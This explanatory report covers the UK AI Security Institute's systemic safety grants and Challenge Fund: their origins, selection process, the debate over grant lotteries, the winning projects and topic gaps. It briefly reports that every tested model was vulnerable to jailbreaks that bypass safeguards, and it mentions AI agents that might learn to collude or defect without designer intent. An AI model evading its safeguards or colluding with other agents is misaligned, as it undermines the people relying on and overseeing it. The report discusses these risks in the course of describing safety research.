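# UK AI Security Institute grants to universities: the Systemic AI Safety Grants and the Challenge Fund

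## What are these grants, and why did the AI Security Institute start funding universities?

The Systemic AI Safety Grants and the Challenge Fund are UK government schemes that pay outside researchers to study the risks of artificial intelligence. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, set up both. Ministers announced the systemic grants in May 2024 with a budget of up to £8.5 million, and AISI picked 20 projects in the first round. The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025 with £5 million. Both schemes cap awards at £200,000.

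Universities, businesses, civil society groups and public bodies could apply for the systemic grants, and universities and non-profit organisations could apply for the Challenge Fund. University researchers led most of the first 20 projects. The sums are small by AISI's standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, roughly nine times the two grant budgets combined.

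### The bodies behind the money

The government created AISI in the run-up to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. Its main work is evaluating AI models, often with the cooperation of their developers, to find out what dangerous things the models can do and how well their safeguards work.

During the life of the grants, AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had set up in February 2023. Andy Burnham abolished DSIT, the ministry that had promised the £8.5 million, in July 2026, in his first week as prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists AISI among the functions moving to the Cabinet Office, while science and innovation went to an enlarged business department. In *Burnham's First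 Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) judged AI policy to be the most fragmented area after the reshuffle.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the country's main public research funder. It includes the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which mostly funds university research, and Innovate UK, which supports innovation in businesses. AISI needed them because the systemic grants were the first grant scheme it had ever delivered, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. UKRI regularly runs competitions of this kind and already had reviewers and eligibility rules.

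### The announcement in Seoul

Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan announced the programme on 22 May 2024, the second day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK and South Korea co-hosted the summit, which followed the one at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, the money would fund research on protecting society from risks such as deepfakes and cyber-attacks, and on harnessing AI's benefits, such as higher productivity.

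Shahar Avin and Christopher Summerfield, AISI's research director, were to lead the programme from inside the institute. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, where Avin was a senior research associate, confirmed that he would join AISI on secondment. The named delivery partners were UKRI and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Applicants had to be in the UK, but the government encouraged them to bring in collaborators from abroad.

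AISI planned the grants in two phases from the start. In its first guidance page, the UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), it expected to make around 20 "exploratory or proof-of-concept grants" and then to invite bids for more substantial research programmes. It made no firm commitment to the second phase, saying only that promising projects "could" receive further funding and that the total was "up to" £8.5 million. Donelan also spoke of "Phase 2 of my plan" in Seoul, but she meant her wider AI policy. She said that tests for AI models were now in place and that the next job was to make AI safe across the whole of society. Both phases of the grants were part of that next job.

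### Looking past the model

AISI was set up to test AI models, and had at first concentrated on how people could misuse them and how they could do accidental harm. But according to the UK government's guidance page, the danger to the public depends just as much on the systems and infrastructure around a model. AISI wanted research on these to begin before companies released more advanced models.

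AISI's own test results strengthened the case, although ministers did not connect the two. Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research* covered the announcement alongside the institute's first published results, released only days earlier. Testers had examined five unnamed models and found all of them highly vulnerable to basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Some gave harmful answers even without much effort to extract them. If a determined user can get round the protections inside a model, it makes sense to have protections outside it as well. In February 2025 Donelan's successor, Peter Kyle, still reported that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attacks on its safeguards.

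AISI called the new field systemic AI safety. Its call for proposals, *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, defined this as "safeguarding the societal systems and critical infrastructure into which AI is being deployed". Model safety, by contrast, means testing and changing a model so that it does less harm.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) used cyber-attacks to illustrate the difference between model evaluations and systemic work. A model evaluation tests whether a model can help someone carry out an attack. Systemic work examines the power grid or hospital network that the attacker might hit, to find out how vulnerable it is to an attacker with AI assistance and how its operators could make it less so, perhaps by using AI in its defence. This requires different expertise from evaluating models, and the findings stay useful even if the attacker is using a model that AISI has never tested.

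The same distinction applies to misinformation. A developer can train an image generator to refuse certain requests, which is model safety. In Seoul, the UK government gave the example of a proposal to slow the spread of fake images by intervening on the platforms where people share them.

Other risks involve no attacker. AISI's list of suggested topics, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects and focus areas* (2024), included "systemic overreliance", where many users or infrastructure companies rely on AI so heavily that they act on its mistakes or are unprepared when it suddenly stops working. Banks can have this problem even with an accurate, well-behaved model if they all use the same one and none has a fallback. AISI asked how much reliance would be acceptable, given how easily an operator could switch to another model and how critical the task is. It also raised the opposite problem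 of people relying on AI too little.

Interaction between AI agents is harder to classify. Agents are AI systems that take actions, such as operating software, rather than only answering questions. AISI wanted to know what happens when agents from different sources meet "in the wild". Each agent might pass its own evaluation, but problems might appear only when they interact. For example, two trading agents might learn to collude. AISI counted this as systemic, which seems right, but researchers who study it will spend much of their time examining how models behave, so the two kinds of safety overlap.

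The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* traced systemic AI safety to two older bodies of work: sociotechnical research, which studies AI together with the people and organisations that use it, and the branch of engineering that deals with the safety of whole systems such as industrial plants. Drawing on such broad work risks leaving the field without a clear boundary. AISI listed misinformation, critical infrastructure, changes in the labour market and infrastructure for AI agents as suitable topics, and most research on AI and society would fit under one of those. The main limit was AISI's stated preference for proposals with concrete, actionable approaches to significant risks.

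### What phase one was for

The AI Security Institute set three goals for phase one:

- to develop an initial understanding of the risks from deploying the most advanced AI in key sectors
- to build a wider research community around those risks
- to identify promising mitigations that it could promote in later phases

These aims are modest. AISI asked the first 20 teams to survey the field and suggest what might be worth building, not to make a hospital or a payment system measurably safer within a year. The third goal is useful only if later phases happen.

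In autumn 2024, AISI said it wanted to be ready for continued rapid progress in AI and much wider adoption across the economy "in the next 2-5 years", or between late 2026 and late 2029. It also assumed that models would become more capable, more personalised and more connected to one another.

The second goal explains most of the decision to pay outsiders. Researchers need to know how a sector such as healthcare or banking works to find out what could go wrong when a hospital or bank adopts AI, and most people who test models for a living don't. In the AI Safety Institute's official listing, *Systemic Safety Grants*, AISI said it wanted to "crowdsource ideas" from academics, policymakers and entrepreneurs, and to fund "groups we have little awareness of or so far underestimated". It hoped to start a new field of research and to get the results, such as new technical tools, into government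 use quickly. Summerfield talked in Seoul about generating a huge body of ideas. Small awards to many teams suit that purpose better than one large research centre would, since AISI did not yet know which ideas were good or who had them.

### A new government and a new name

After Labour won the July 2024 general election, Kyle took over from Donelan and kept the programme. When applications opened on 15 October 2024, the total was still £8.5 million and AISI still planned about 20 grants. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* now put the first phase at £4 million, with the rest to follow "in due course".

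The partners had changed, though. In the October launch notice, the UK government named EPSRC and Innovate UK but not the Alan Turing Institute, which had been a partner in May, and it gave no reason for the change. Researchers at the Turing later won one of the 20 grants, which would have looked like a conflict of interest if their institute had still been helping to run the competition.

Kyle also presented the scheme differently. He said his priority was "speeding up the adoption of AI across the country" to bring growth and better public services, and that people would accept this only if they trusted the technology. Safety research was a way to earn that trust. Donelan had talked about benefits too, so the emphasis changed more than the direction, and the definition of systemic safety stayed the same. At the same time, the government promised narrow legislation for the few companies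 that develop the most powerful models. On paper, it was sensible to regulate those developers by law and use grants to fund research on the places where everyone else would use their models.

On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* tied the new name to risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, that other parts of DSIT were dealing with those subjects.

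Accounts differ on whether this was a real change. Kyle insisted the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the institute's original mandate.

The systemic grants were planned before the Munich speech. Applications closed in November 2024, and AISI planned to decide on the awards by mid-January and start the projects on 5 February, nine days before the speech. Researchers therefore wrote their proposals while the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the winners, which include projects on AI risk training for trade union members and on the use of AI in local government, subjects far removed from weapons and organised crime.

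The Challenge Fund reflects the institute's new name. It opened on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after the speech, and the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* presented it as reinforcing the institute's "renewed security focus". Ministers called it the first grant fund created under the AI Security Institute, which is true only because the systemic grants predate the name change. Kyle's argument about trust and adoption stayed the same. The new fund was closed to businesses but open to researchers abroad, whom the systemic grants had allowed only as partners of a UK organisation.

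| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Up to £8.5 million, of which £4 million for phase one | £5 million |
| Award size | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| Opening date | 15 October 2024 (announced 22 May 2024) | 5 March 2025 |
| Who could apply | UK-based universities, businesses, civil society organisations and public bodies, with international partners allowed | Academic institutions and non-profit organisations in the UK and abroad |

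## How were the 20 systemic safety projects chosen?

When the AI Safety Institute (AISI) took applications for systemic grants in autumn 2024, project leads had to be employed by one of two kinds of organisation. The first was a UK organisation registered as eligible for UKRI funding, such as a university. The second was a non-academic body that could receive a government subsidy and offer a research environment "of international standing". Freelance researchers could not apply. The winners later included the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. AISI welcomed applicants at any career stage and particularly valued teams that combined academics with people from industry and civil society.

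The lecturer could lead one application and co-lead one other, provided the two projects together took up no more than her full working time. Her university could submit as many applications as it had willing leads. For popular schemes, UKRI sometimes caps the number per institution instead. Salmon (2026), in *The challenges of grant assessment reform*, mentions a doctoral training award for which each organisation could lead only one bid. Such caps keep the number of applications down, but universities then have to choose between their own researchers, and there is some anecdotal evidence that they do this less well than funders. A cap would also have suited AISI badly, because it hoped to find groups it had never heard of, and a university with only one bid would probably put forward someone with a reputation.

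Applicants could include a co-lead from abroad, but that person could not take over if the UK lead left the project. Up to 30% of the total cost could go to international partners, and the application had to explain what they would add. UKRI paid the UK organisation, which passed on the foreign share and had to carry out its own checks on the partner. Two of the 20 winning teams included institutions abroad, one in Canada and one in Australia.

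### The sift and the panel

Applicants initially gave an approximate budget of up to £200,000 and did not have to break it down. Only those shortlisted had to send UKRI detailed costs, information about their partners and material for background checks. This spared almost three-quarters of applicants the extra work. It also made speculative applications easier, which must have led more people to apply.

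AISI said successful proposals would be "innovative, relevant, feasible, and actionable". The guidance did not rank these criteria, and they can conflict. The more original an applicant's idea was, the harder it would be to promise results within the 12-month grant. "Actionable" favoured projects that produced something a hospital manager or regulator could use over those that only described a problem. AISI had the most influence over "relevant", since it had defined the field and published the list of sample topics.

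EPSRC and Innovate UK ran the review on AISI's behalf, using reviewers from outside both UKRI and AISI. UKRI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024) was an open call for volunteer reviewers from industry and the charity sector as well as research. Reviewers had a week to score their applications, which UKRI expected to take about three hours.

More than 150 people took part. At three hours each, they would have spent about 450 hours on just over 300 applications, or about an hour and a half per application, split among all its readers. That seems defensible for a first cut of small exploratory grants, but it's not much time to tell a good proposal from a slightly better one.

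More reviewers per application would have made the scores more consistent. The UK Metascience Unit is a small team spanning DSIT and UKRI that runs experiments on research funding. Its report *A year in metascience* (2025) describes how consistently reviewers scored applications in a different UKRI competition. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), consistency rose from 0.4 with three reviewers per application to 0.7 with nine. With only a few reviewers, then, an application's score depends a good deal on who reviews it. Nine reviewers for each of AISI's 300 applications would have meant 2,700 reviews, or 18 ten-minute reviews from each of the 150 volunteers.

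An expert panel assessed the reviewers' shortlist of 82 applications on merit and potential impact. Siân John, an EPSRC member and chief technology officer of the cyber-security company NCC Group, chaired the panel. The panel made recommendations, and AISI chose the 20 winners.

| Stage | Who judged | Applications in | Applications through | Share through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review and sift | More than 150 outside reviewers | Over 300 | 82 | About 27% |
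| Panel and final choice | Expert panel advised, AISI decided | 82 | 20 | 24% |
| Whole process | | Over 300 | 20 | Under 7% |

These odds are low by the standards of British research funding. EPSRC funded 31% of applications in 2019–20, 36% in 2020–21, 30% in 2021–22 and 26% in 2022–23, according to figures Times Higher Education took from UKRI's database. Across all its councils, UKRI had an award rate of 21% in 2024–25, the financial year in which AISI chose its projects, and 19% in 2025–26. The lecturer's initial chance was about a third of the UKRI average. If she reached the shortlist, her chance rose to roughly that of an average EPSRC applicant in 2022–23.

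The comparison is a little unfair to AISI. EPSRC's figures cover many kinds of grant, most of them confined to engineering and the physical sciences, while the systemic grants were open to every discipline and to businesses. AISI had also planned on about 20 awards from the start, so the success rate depended almost entirely on how many people applied. A rate under 7% shows that demand was high. With about 280 rejections, the judges very likely turned down some proposals that were as good as the ones they funded.

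### Did AISI draw lots?

AISI told applicants that it "may use partial randomisation" when deciding which applications went from the sift to the panel. Partial randomisation means deciding some applications by lottery, usually those that reviewers cannot separate on merit.

There is no public confirmation that AISI used partial randomisation. When it announced the winners, it attributed the shortlist to the outside reviewers and did not mention a lottery. The UK Metascience Unit reported that it had run trials of partial randomisation during roughly the same period, but its summary did not name the competitions. The shortlist's size is weak evidence against a lottery, because a lottery normally fills a fixed number of places and 82 looks more like the number of applications that scored above some threshold. Reviewers' scores alone most likely determined the shortlist, though a draw among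 a few tied applications would also fit AISI's description.

The clause probably reflects the earlier work of Shahar Avin, who led the programme from inside AISI and had published a paper called "Mavericks and lotteries" in a philosophy of science journal in 2019. *A Partial History of Partial Randomisation* (Stafford, 2024) places that paper in a debate that goes back at least to 1998, when Daniel Greenberg argued in *The Lancet* that funders should stop pretending chance played no part in their decisions. In 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council became the first major government funder to use a lottery. The argument for lotteries is that reviewers can spot weak proposals but cannot reliably rank the strong ones. Their ranking of the strong ones therefore depends partly on luck and partly on their prejudices, and an open draw removes the prejudices.

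In the most common type of grant lottery, the funder sets a minimum standard and draws the winners from all the proposals that meet it, with equal odds, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). The European Research Council, the Volkswagen Foundation and the British Academy have all used this type.

A narrower design uses the draw only for applications near the cut-off. Suppose a panel has room for 80 applications, and reviewers rate 50 as clearly strong and another 90 as good but too close to rank. The funder sends the 50 straight to the panel and draws the other 30 from the 90, so each of the 90 has a one in three chance of reaching the panel.

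A funder can also draw lots before any expert reads the proposals. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) cites a study that linked this approach, in a German scheme, to a higher proportion of women and a lower estimated cost. In *'Lottery First' methods*, the Research on Research Institute advertised a session for funders on replacing part of the usual ranking with random selection.

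A lottery at AISI's sift would have had lower stakes than most. The British Academy uses its lottery as the last step, and whoever it picks gets the money. At AISI it would have decided only who went before the panel. The lecturer could still have missed out on a grant through bad luck, but she would have needed the panel's approval to get one.

### What happened where funders tried it

The best British evidence comes from the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, which has used a lottery for its Small Research Grants since 2022. Its fellows check each application against a quality threshold, which about 60% pass, and a draw among those decides the awards. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) set out the results of the first three years:

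- The pool of applicants grew by about 70%, and the latest round drew over 1,100 applications, compared with about 600 before the lottery.
- Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage went from 13% of applications and 11% of awards to 19% and 17%.
- Black and Black British researchers went from 3% of applications and 2% of awards to 4% and 3%.
- The share of awards going to independent researchers and to institutions outside Oxford, Cambridge and London rose from 85% to 87%.

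The gain in diversity that the Academy reported was real, but most of it came from a change in who applied. Asian and Asian British researchers' share of awards was two percentage points below their share of applications both before and after the lottery was introduced. A fair draw doesn't favour any group, so the remaining gap must come from the quality check or from chance.

Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, tested whether the lottery caused the change. They compared applicants to the small grants with applicants to two of the Academy's fellowship schemes, before and after the switch, to allow for trends affecting all its applicants. They found about 500 extra applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. Emond works at the Academy, so the study is not fully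 independent, but its design is much better than a simple before-and-after comparison.

Applicants seem to accept lotteries. The Academy's chief executive said that rejected researchers took the outcome better than before, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). Losing a draw is presumably easier than hearing that your work ranked 21st. The Volkswagen Foundation, a large private funder in Germany, received no complaints from applicants, and the jury members who had doubts at first all changed their minds.

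There is less evidence on the quality of the research. The Academy extended its trial to 2028 partly because its grants last up to two years and three years of data were too few to judge results. The Volkswagen Foundation has compared projects its jury picked with projects drawn by lottery from those the jury considered good enough. DORA, an initiative to reform how institutions judge research, reports in *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* that publications, patents and effects on careers were very similar in the two groups. The jury's choices among good proposals therefore made little measurable difference.

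One of critics' two main complaints is that a draw among all proposals above a threshold can select a weaker proposal over one that is better in every respect. Confining the draw to near-ties mostly avoids this.

The other complaint is about how to decide which applications enter the draw. Coe, in *Metascience comes of age*, points out that a funder still needs ordinary peer review, with all its faults, to make that decision. He also argues that if two applications differ by 0.2 of a mark, somebody thought one was better, and that a funder who ignores that difference has no principled reason to count a difference of one mark, or ten.

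Coe is right that reviewers still have to read the applications, so a lottery saves less work than it might seem to. His argument about the marks is less convincing, because a funder can measure how much scores depend on who reviews an application, as the Metascience Unit's figures show. It can then limit the draw to applications that other reviewers might well have ranked in the opposite order. Under that rule, a gap of 0.2 would often count as a tie, but a gap of ten marks would not.

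The growth in applications would have been the bigger drawback for AISI. With a fixed budget, a rise from 600 to 1,100 applicants cuts the success rate by almost half, and AISI's was already under 7%. The Metascience Unit concluded from its own simulations and trials that there was too little evidence to call partial randomisation highly effective.

UKRI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. In September 2026 it announced eight changes to its grant assessment in response to heavy demand and AI-written applications, and none of them was a lottery. The changes included a first check by UKRI staff and wider use of distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals. In the Metascience Unit's trial, decisions came 53–65% faster with distributed peer review than in typical UKRI competitions.

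### AISI's final say

Outside experts did nearly all the judging, but AISI chose the projects. It promised to base its choice on the panel's recommendations and "in line with the programme's objectives", which allowed it to reject a proposal the panel had ranked highly.

A funder has good reasons to keep that freedom. A panel that scores proposals one at a time can end up with six studies of hospital chatbots in its top 20 and none of the power grid. Someone has to look at the whole set, and AISI wanted a broad survey of the field to guide the larger grants it was planning. Its staff also test advanced models and may know about risks that university reviewers don't. And if a project is meant to give government something to act on, it makes sense to ask the officials who would have to do so.

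Like AISI, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the UK government set up to fund high-risk research, makes its funding decisions in-house. ARIA (2024) describes outside review as a source of "additional data points" for those decisions. UKRI is moving partly in the same direction. It is giving its programme directors more freedom over how they assess applications, and testing a scoring method that weighs a proposal's excellence against the competition's strategic aims.

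However, unlike a research council, AISI does research of its own. *Our Research Agenda* describes AISI as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security, and sets out its priorities and its approach to technical solutions. AISI told applicants for the systemic grants that it wanted work to "complement" what it had already done. Suppose the lecturer had proposed to show that AISI's model tests reveal little about what goes wrong in hospitals, or that hospitals should adopt AI more slowly than ministers wanted. AISI would have made the final decision on her proposal while having a stake in the answer. It might well have funded her anyway. But applicants can guess what a funder wants to hear, and some will have chosen safer subjects without being asked. British research policy has a long-standing rule against this sort of thing, the Haldane principle, under which researchers,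 not ministers, should decide which individual projects deserve public money.

There is some evidence that AISI did not simply buy research for its own programme. The winners include a philosophical project on how AI should handle hard choices and one on AI risk in the workplace, neither of which looks much like model testing. The grant terms also protect researchers, but only those who won funding. Grant holders own the intellectual property in their results and must make every reasonable effort to publish them and to release any software as open source, so AISI would find it hard to suppress an unwelcome finding.

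AISI announced how many applications reached the panel and which ones won, but not how the panel ranked them. It may have funded the panel's top 20 or picked freely from all 82. AISI could settle most of the doubt, without embarrassing any rejected applicant, by publishing how many of the panel's top 20 it funded.

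## Which institutions won, and which topics were favoured?

Universities led 17 of the 20 projects. Oxford led three, Edinburgh and King's College London two each, and ten other universities one each. The Alan Turing Institute, the Health and Safety Executive's research centre and the company Newton's Tree led the other three. The table's entries come from the AI Security Institute's list of winners, which names 48 project leads.

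| First-named organisation | Partners | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | None listed | AI-made disinformation during security incidents |
| University of Cambridge | Anglia Ruskin University | AI in local government |
| Coventry University | None listed | Artificial data for developing self-driving vehicles |
| University of East Anglia | University of Sussex Business School | Accountability for AI, probably in education |
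| University of Edinburgh | None listed | AI guidance for investment |
| University of Edinburgh | None listed | AI agents in competitive and cooperative games |
| University of Glasgow | University of Edinburgh | AI in smart glasses and other wearables |
| Health and Safety Executive Science and Research Centre | Emlyn Square | AI in high-hazard industries |
| Imperial College London | None listed | Running AI models confidentially |
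| King's College London | Seabot Maritime, Frontier Robotics | Workforce skills for AI-controlled machinery |
| King's College London | None listed | Cooperation among AI agents |
| University of Leeds | None listed | AI agents in telecoms |
| Newton's Tree | None listed | Oversight of language models in clinical care |
| University of Nottingham | None listed | Investigating and learning from AI incidents |
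| University of Oxford | None listed | Safety of AI agents that operate computers |
| University of Oxford | McGill University, Mila | AI agents for checking information |
| University of Oxford | None listed | AI and hard choices |
| Queen Mary University of London | None listed | Helping workers deal with AI risks |
| University of Southampton | University College London, Queensland University of Technology | AI that works out where a photo was taken |
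| Ulster University | None listed | AI in judges' decisions |

### Mostly older universities, mostly in the south

Excluding Newton's Tree, organisations in London (five), the South East (four) and the East of England (two) led 11 of the 19 projects. The East Midlands had two, counting the Health and Safety Executive's centre in Buxton, and the West Midlands and Yorkshire had one each. Scotland had three, a large share for a nation with about 8% of the UK's population. Northern Ireland had one and Wales none. No university in the North West, the North East or the South West led a project, which leaves out Manchester and Bristol, both large centres of AI research.

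At least nine of the 20 lead organisations, or 45%, are in Oxford, Cambridge or London. For the British Academy's small grants, the equivalent share was 13% after the Academy introduced its lottery. The humanities are spread more evenly around the country than AI research, so some of that gap would exist under any selection method.

Ten of the 13 lead universities belong to the Russell Group, an association of 24 research-intensive universities, and those ten led 14 of the 17 university projects. The other three are East Anglia, Ulster and Coventry. Coventry, a polytechnic until 1992, is the only lead university from the large group that gained university status in 1992 or later. Anglia Ruskin, also in that group, is a partner on the Cambridge project.

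AISI has not published a list of applicants, so it's impossible to tell whether the older universities had a higher success rate or just submitted more bids. The total number of applications is also uncertain. Ulster University put it at 451 and AISI at "over 300", but Ulster's figure may include bids that never reached the reviewers.

### Few partners on paper

Thirteen of the 20 projects list a single organisation. Only two have overseas partners. One Oxford project lists McGill University and Mila, an AI research institute, both in Montreal, and Southampton's project lists Queensland University of Technology. No institution from the United States or the European Union is on the list.

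Companies are also scarce, even though Innovate UK helped run the competition. Newton's Tree is the only company leading a project. Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics are partners of King's College London, and Emlyn Square is a partner of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). AISI said it preferred mixed teams, but only the King's team on its list includes both a university and a company, and the list has no unions or campaign groups.

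The list doesn't show all the collaboration, though. Coventry University's *Systemic Risk of Using AI-Generated Synthetic Data in Autonomous Vehicle Development* names the vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA as a collaborator. *Nowhere to Hide?*, by the campaigning charity Privacy International, describes the Southampton project as a joint effort with the charity. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Claudine Tinsman*, the university's researchers work with union leaders through the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions. That makes at least four mixed teams out of 20.

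The funding rules probably explain why such groups stayed off the list. The AI Safety Institute told applicants that "project partners" should contribute money or effort and should not normally claim funds, apart from minor costs such as travel. A company with its own research budget can cover its share of the work, but a small charity would have to work for free unless the university hired it as a subcontractor.

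### Invited subjects and funded subjects

AISI sorted the winners into seven topic groups but did not say which project belonged where. Matching titles to its descriptions gives seven projects on high-stakes fields such as healthcare, finance and law, three on workers and three on securing AI infrastructure. Misinformation, privacy and the interaction of AI agents have two each, and AI decision-making has one. (The East Anglia project is the least certain. Education is on AISI's list of high-stakes fields, and no other project fits it.)

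These groups cover only funded projects, so they don't show which topics went unfunded. Before applications opened, the AI Security Institute published a list of ten sectors in which it wanted ideas, and about nine of the 20 funded projects fall within one of them.

| Sector AISI invited | Awards | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy and media | 2 | Both on misinformation, neither mainly on elections |
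| Education | 1 | Probably the East Anglia project |
| Economy and labour market | 1 | Workforce skills, not jobs or pay |
| Health, biosafety and biosecurity | 1 | Clinical care, nothing on biosecurity |
| Finance and insurance | 1 | Investment, nothing on insurance |
| Law | 1 | Judges' decisions |
| Emergency services | 0 | |
| Transport | 1 | Self-driving vehicles |
| Food, water and energy | 0 | |
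| Communications and information technology | 1 | Telecoms, nothing on defence against cyber-attacks |

Most of the other 11 projects cut across sectors. AI agents, one of the themes AISI had invited, were the clear favourite. Four projects, including the Leeds one on telecoms, are mainly about how agents behave, and six of the 20 titles contain "agents" or "agentic". Companies have since deployed agents widely, so this looks like a good choice. AISI had also asked for ways to price AI risk through markets and insurance, but it awarded no grants for that.

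Energy is the most surprising gap. When applications opened, the UK government named healthcare and energy services as examples of critical sectors. The AI Security Institute's grants page gives financial markets, healthcare and energy grids as examples of the systems at stake. Its announcement of the winners has a nearly identical sentence with transport in place of energy grids, which is closer to what it funded. The project nearest to energy is HSE's, which concerns high-hazard industries; these include refineries and chemical works, though neither is part of the grid.

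Similarly, none of the 20 titles is about defending a power network or a hospital against an attacker who uses AI, though a few winners work on the security of AI systems themselves. AISI itself used cyber-attacks to illustrate systemic work, and Research Connect's *First Call of Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants to Open Soon* listed the protection of energy or healthcare systems from AI-enabled attack among the kinds of research AISI wanted.

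AISI had asked how to steer technology towards making employees more valuable instead of replacing them, and whether AI could help with retraining. The awards in its workers group deal with operators' skills, union members' knowledge of AI risks and decisions in local government. These subjects are worthwhile, but they have little bearing on job losses.

AISI has not said how many applications it received on each subject, so the gaps could mean weak bids or no bids. One plausible cause is the choice of delivery partners. Economists and political scientists usually get their research council money from the Economic and Social Research Council, which had no part in the scheme. They may never have seen the call, while computer scientists deal with EPSRC regularly.

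Access to the sector must have mattered as well, since an outsider would struggle to get into a grid operator within a 12-month grant. The health project belongs to a company that already supplies hospitals with software for managing AI tools, according to NHS Innovation Accelerator's *Newton's Tree*. The company therefore has unusually good access to hospitals, but also a commercial interest in how they oversee AI. A barrister leads the law project, and a safety regulator leads the one on hazardous industries.

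AISI expected to use the first round's results to help choose the larger grants in phase two. The gaps could therefore persist, because there would be no results from subjects without a seed project.

Some winners worked on topics AISI had not listed. Two projects are about privacy, which was not one of its sectors or cross-cutting themes, but they were consistent with the call because AISI had told applicants to suggest problems of their own. The Oxford project on hard choices fits the call less well. AISI described that part of the portfolio as "fundamental improvements to AI decision theory", which sounds a lot like work on the AI itself, and it had ruled out projects that tried to make models more accurate through further training. In practice, AISI drew the boundary between systemic and model safety more loosely than the call implied.

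### Did AISI find people it didn't know?

AISI said it wanted to fund groups it had "little awareness of". If that meant institutions, it mostly failed. The winners included Oxford and Imperial, which people working on AI in the British government already knew. They also included the Alan Turing Institute, which had been AISI's delivery partner in May 2024, and HSE, which is a government body.

The people are a better test. A rough sorting by the first-named lead's field, and by whether the team already had a reputation in AI safety, gives three groups:

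| Background of the team | Projects |
|---|---|
| Already known for work on AI safety or security | 3 |
| Safety science, law, health or employment research | 5 |
| Other fields, mostly computing and engineering | 12 |

The first group consists of the Turing's security researchers, the Oxford team working on agents that operate computers, and Yali Du at King's, who studies cooperation between AI systems. Philip Torr, a member of the Oxford team, had co-written a 2024 *Science* paper on managing extreme risks from AI. No specialist AI safety organisation is on the list.

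The five from other professions are Carl Macrae at Nottingham, John Keers at Ulster, Gina Neff at Queen Mary, Haris Shuaib of Newton's Tree and the HSE team. Macrae studies how organisations learn from accidents. Keers is a barrister and an expert in resolving disputes online, and Neff is a sociologist of technology and work. Shuaib is an NHS consultant clinical scientist, according to The City Menus' *Tanner Health Partners With Newton’s Tree to Advance Responsible AI Adoption*. HSE also regulates employers' use of AI where it affects safety, so its staff know the field as regulators.

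A different definition of AI safety would move a few researchers to another group, but the largest group would stay the largest. Macrae, for example, had already written about accidents involving autonomous systems. The largest group includes specialists in electronics, computer vision, robotics and telecoms, most of whom had built their careers on other problems. Some were leading figures in their fields, such as Michael Bronstein at Oxford in machine learning, but AISI would not have found them by searching the AI safety literature.

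AISI broadened the field, mainly by drawing in computer scientists and engineers from neighbouring areas. That does not fully match the argument for funding outsiders, which rested largely on their knowledge of sectors such as healthcare and banking.

Co-leads make up some of the difference. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* shows that Nick Hawes, a roboticist, shares the hard choices project with Ruth Chang of the law faculty. The team studying local government combines specialists in construction and smart infrastructure with a researcher from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the effects of AI on society. According to the University of Cambridge's *Advancing ethically informed socio-technical safety of AI systems in the public sector*, that team's project builds on research that a university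 AI prize had already funded.

Ulster is the clearest example of what AISI said it was looking for. Its Centre for Legal Technology was new when it won its grant and had no obvious link to the AI safety field. Ulster University's *Exploring Agentic AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) called the project the only one AISI was supporting that focused on law.

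## What did the projects on AI agents, infrastructure, privacy and decisions study and find?

At least four of these ten teams have published results. Three, at Oxford, Leeds and King's College London, work on AI agents. The fourth, at Southampton, studies how well AI can work out where a photo was taken. The Oxford and Leeds papers credit the grant, and the King's paper very probably resulted from the grant too. The Southampton project's leads wrote its paper with two colleagues.

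No papers have turned up yet from Edinburgh's project on games, Imperial's on confidential computing, Glasgow's on wearables or Oxford's on hard choices, at least among the preprints that computing researchers usually post before formal publication. The grants were for 12 months from early 2025. Philosophers often take longer than that to publish, so the lack of papers is less surprising for Oxford's project than for Imperial's.

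### How agents can defect or collude without instructions

Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, Vaishak Belle and Shay Cohen at Edinburgh set out to study how AI agents in games might come to compete or collude "without designer intent", in the AI Security Institute's words. A game here means any situation in which each player's result depends partly on what the others do, and even a very simple one can show the problem.

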